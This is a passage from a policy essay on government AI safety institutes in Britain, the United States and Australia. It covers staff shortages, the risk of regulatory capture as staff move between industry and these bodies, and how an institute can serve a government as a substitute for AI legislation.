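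The shortage of staff is a more serious problem. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that AI experts can easily earn more in private companies, and he wants to recruit them for limited "tours of duty". More money would help, and so would sharing expertise, because it makes little sense for every regulator and every country to build a full testing team. Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other governments.

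Tours of duty raise the risk of capture, in which a public body comes to serve the industry it oversees. AISI employs former OpenAI and Google staff, and some may hope to go back. According to the Society for Computers & Law, a Lords committee warned in 2024 of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture in AI. In the June debate the former minister cited Matt Clifford, once the prime minister's AI adviser, as an "apolitical official". By September Clifford had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research. The chair of the Commons science committee called this "a clear conflict of interest" in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), though she did not accuse him of doing anything improper.

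Refusing to hire anyone from the industry would be a poor solution, as CAISI found when it lost its director over his past at Anthropic. Few other people know how to test these models. An institute would do better to keep staff away from their former employers' models, make them wait before taking a job with a developer, and publish enough of each test for outsiders to check. These rules would not protect an institute from its own government, which has been the greater problem at CAISI.

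### An institute in place of a law

An institute can also make it easier for a government to put off legislation. Australia is the clearest case. Its National AI Plan dropped mandatory guardrails and promised a safety institute. According to IAPP, the country's main trade union body expected the institute to help hold technology companies accountable and ensure that their products complied with the law before going on sale. But the institute's job was to monitor, test and share information, and it had no power to keep a product off the market. Ministers proposed a regulator only after the Medicare breach.

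Britain has had an institute, AISI, for three years and still has no frontier statute. AISI did not necessarily cause the delay, since earlier governments also preferred to leave AI to existing regulators. AISI has arguably strengthened the case for a law, because the Commons committee could point to a respected public body that has to ask permission to do its work.

A legislature could reduce this risk by passing an if-then rule that the institute's findings would trigger. The institute's tests would then have legal consequences, which they do not have today in Britain, the United States or Australia.
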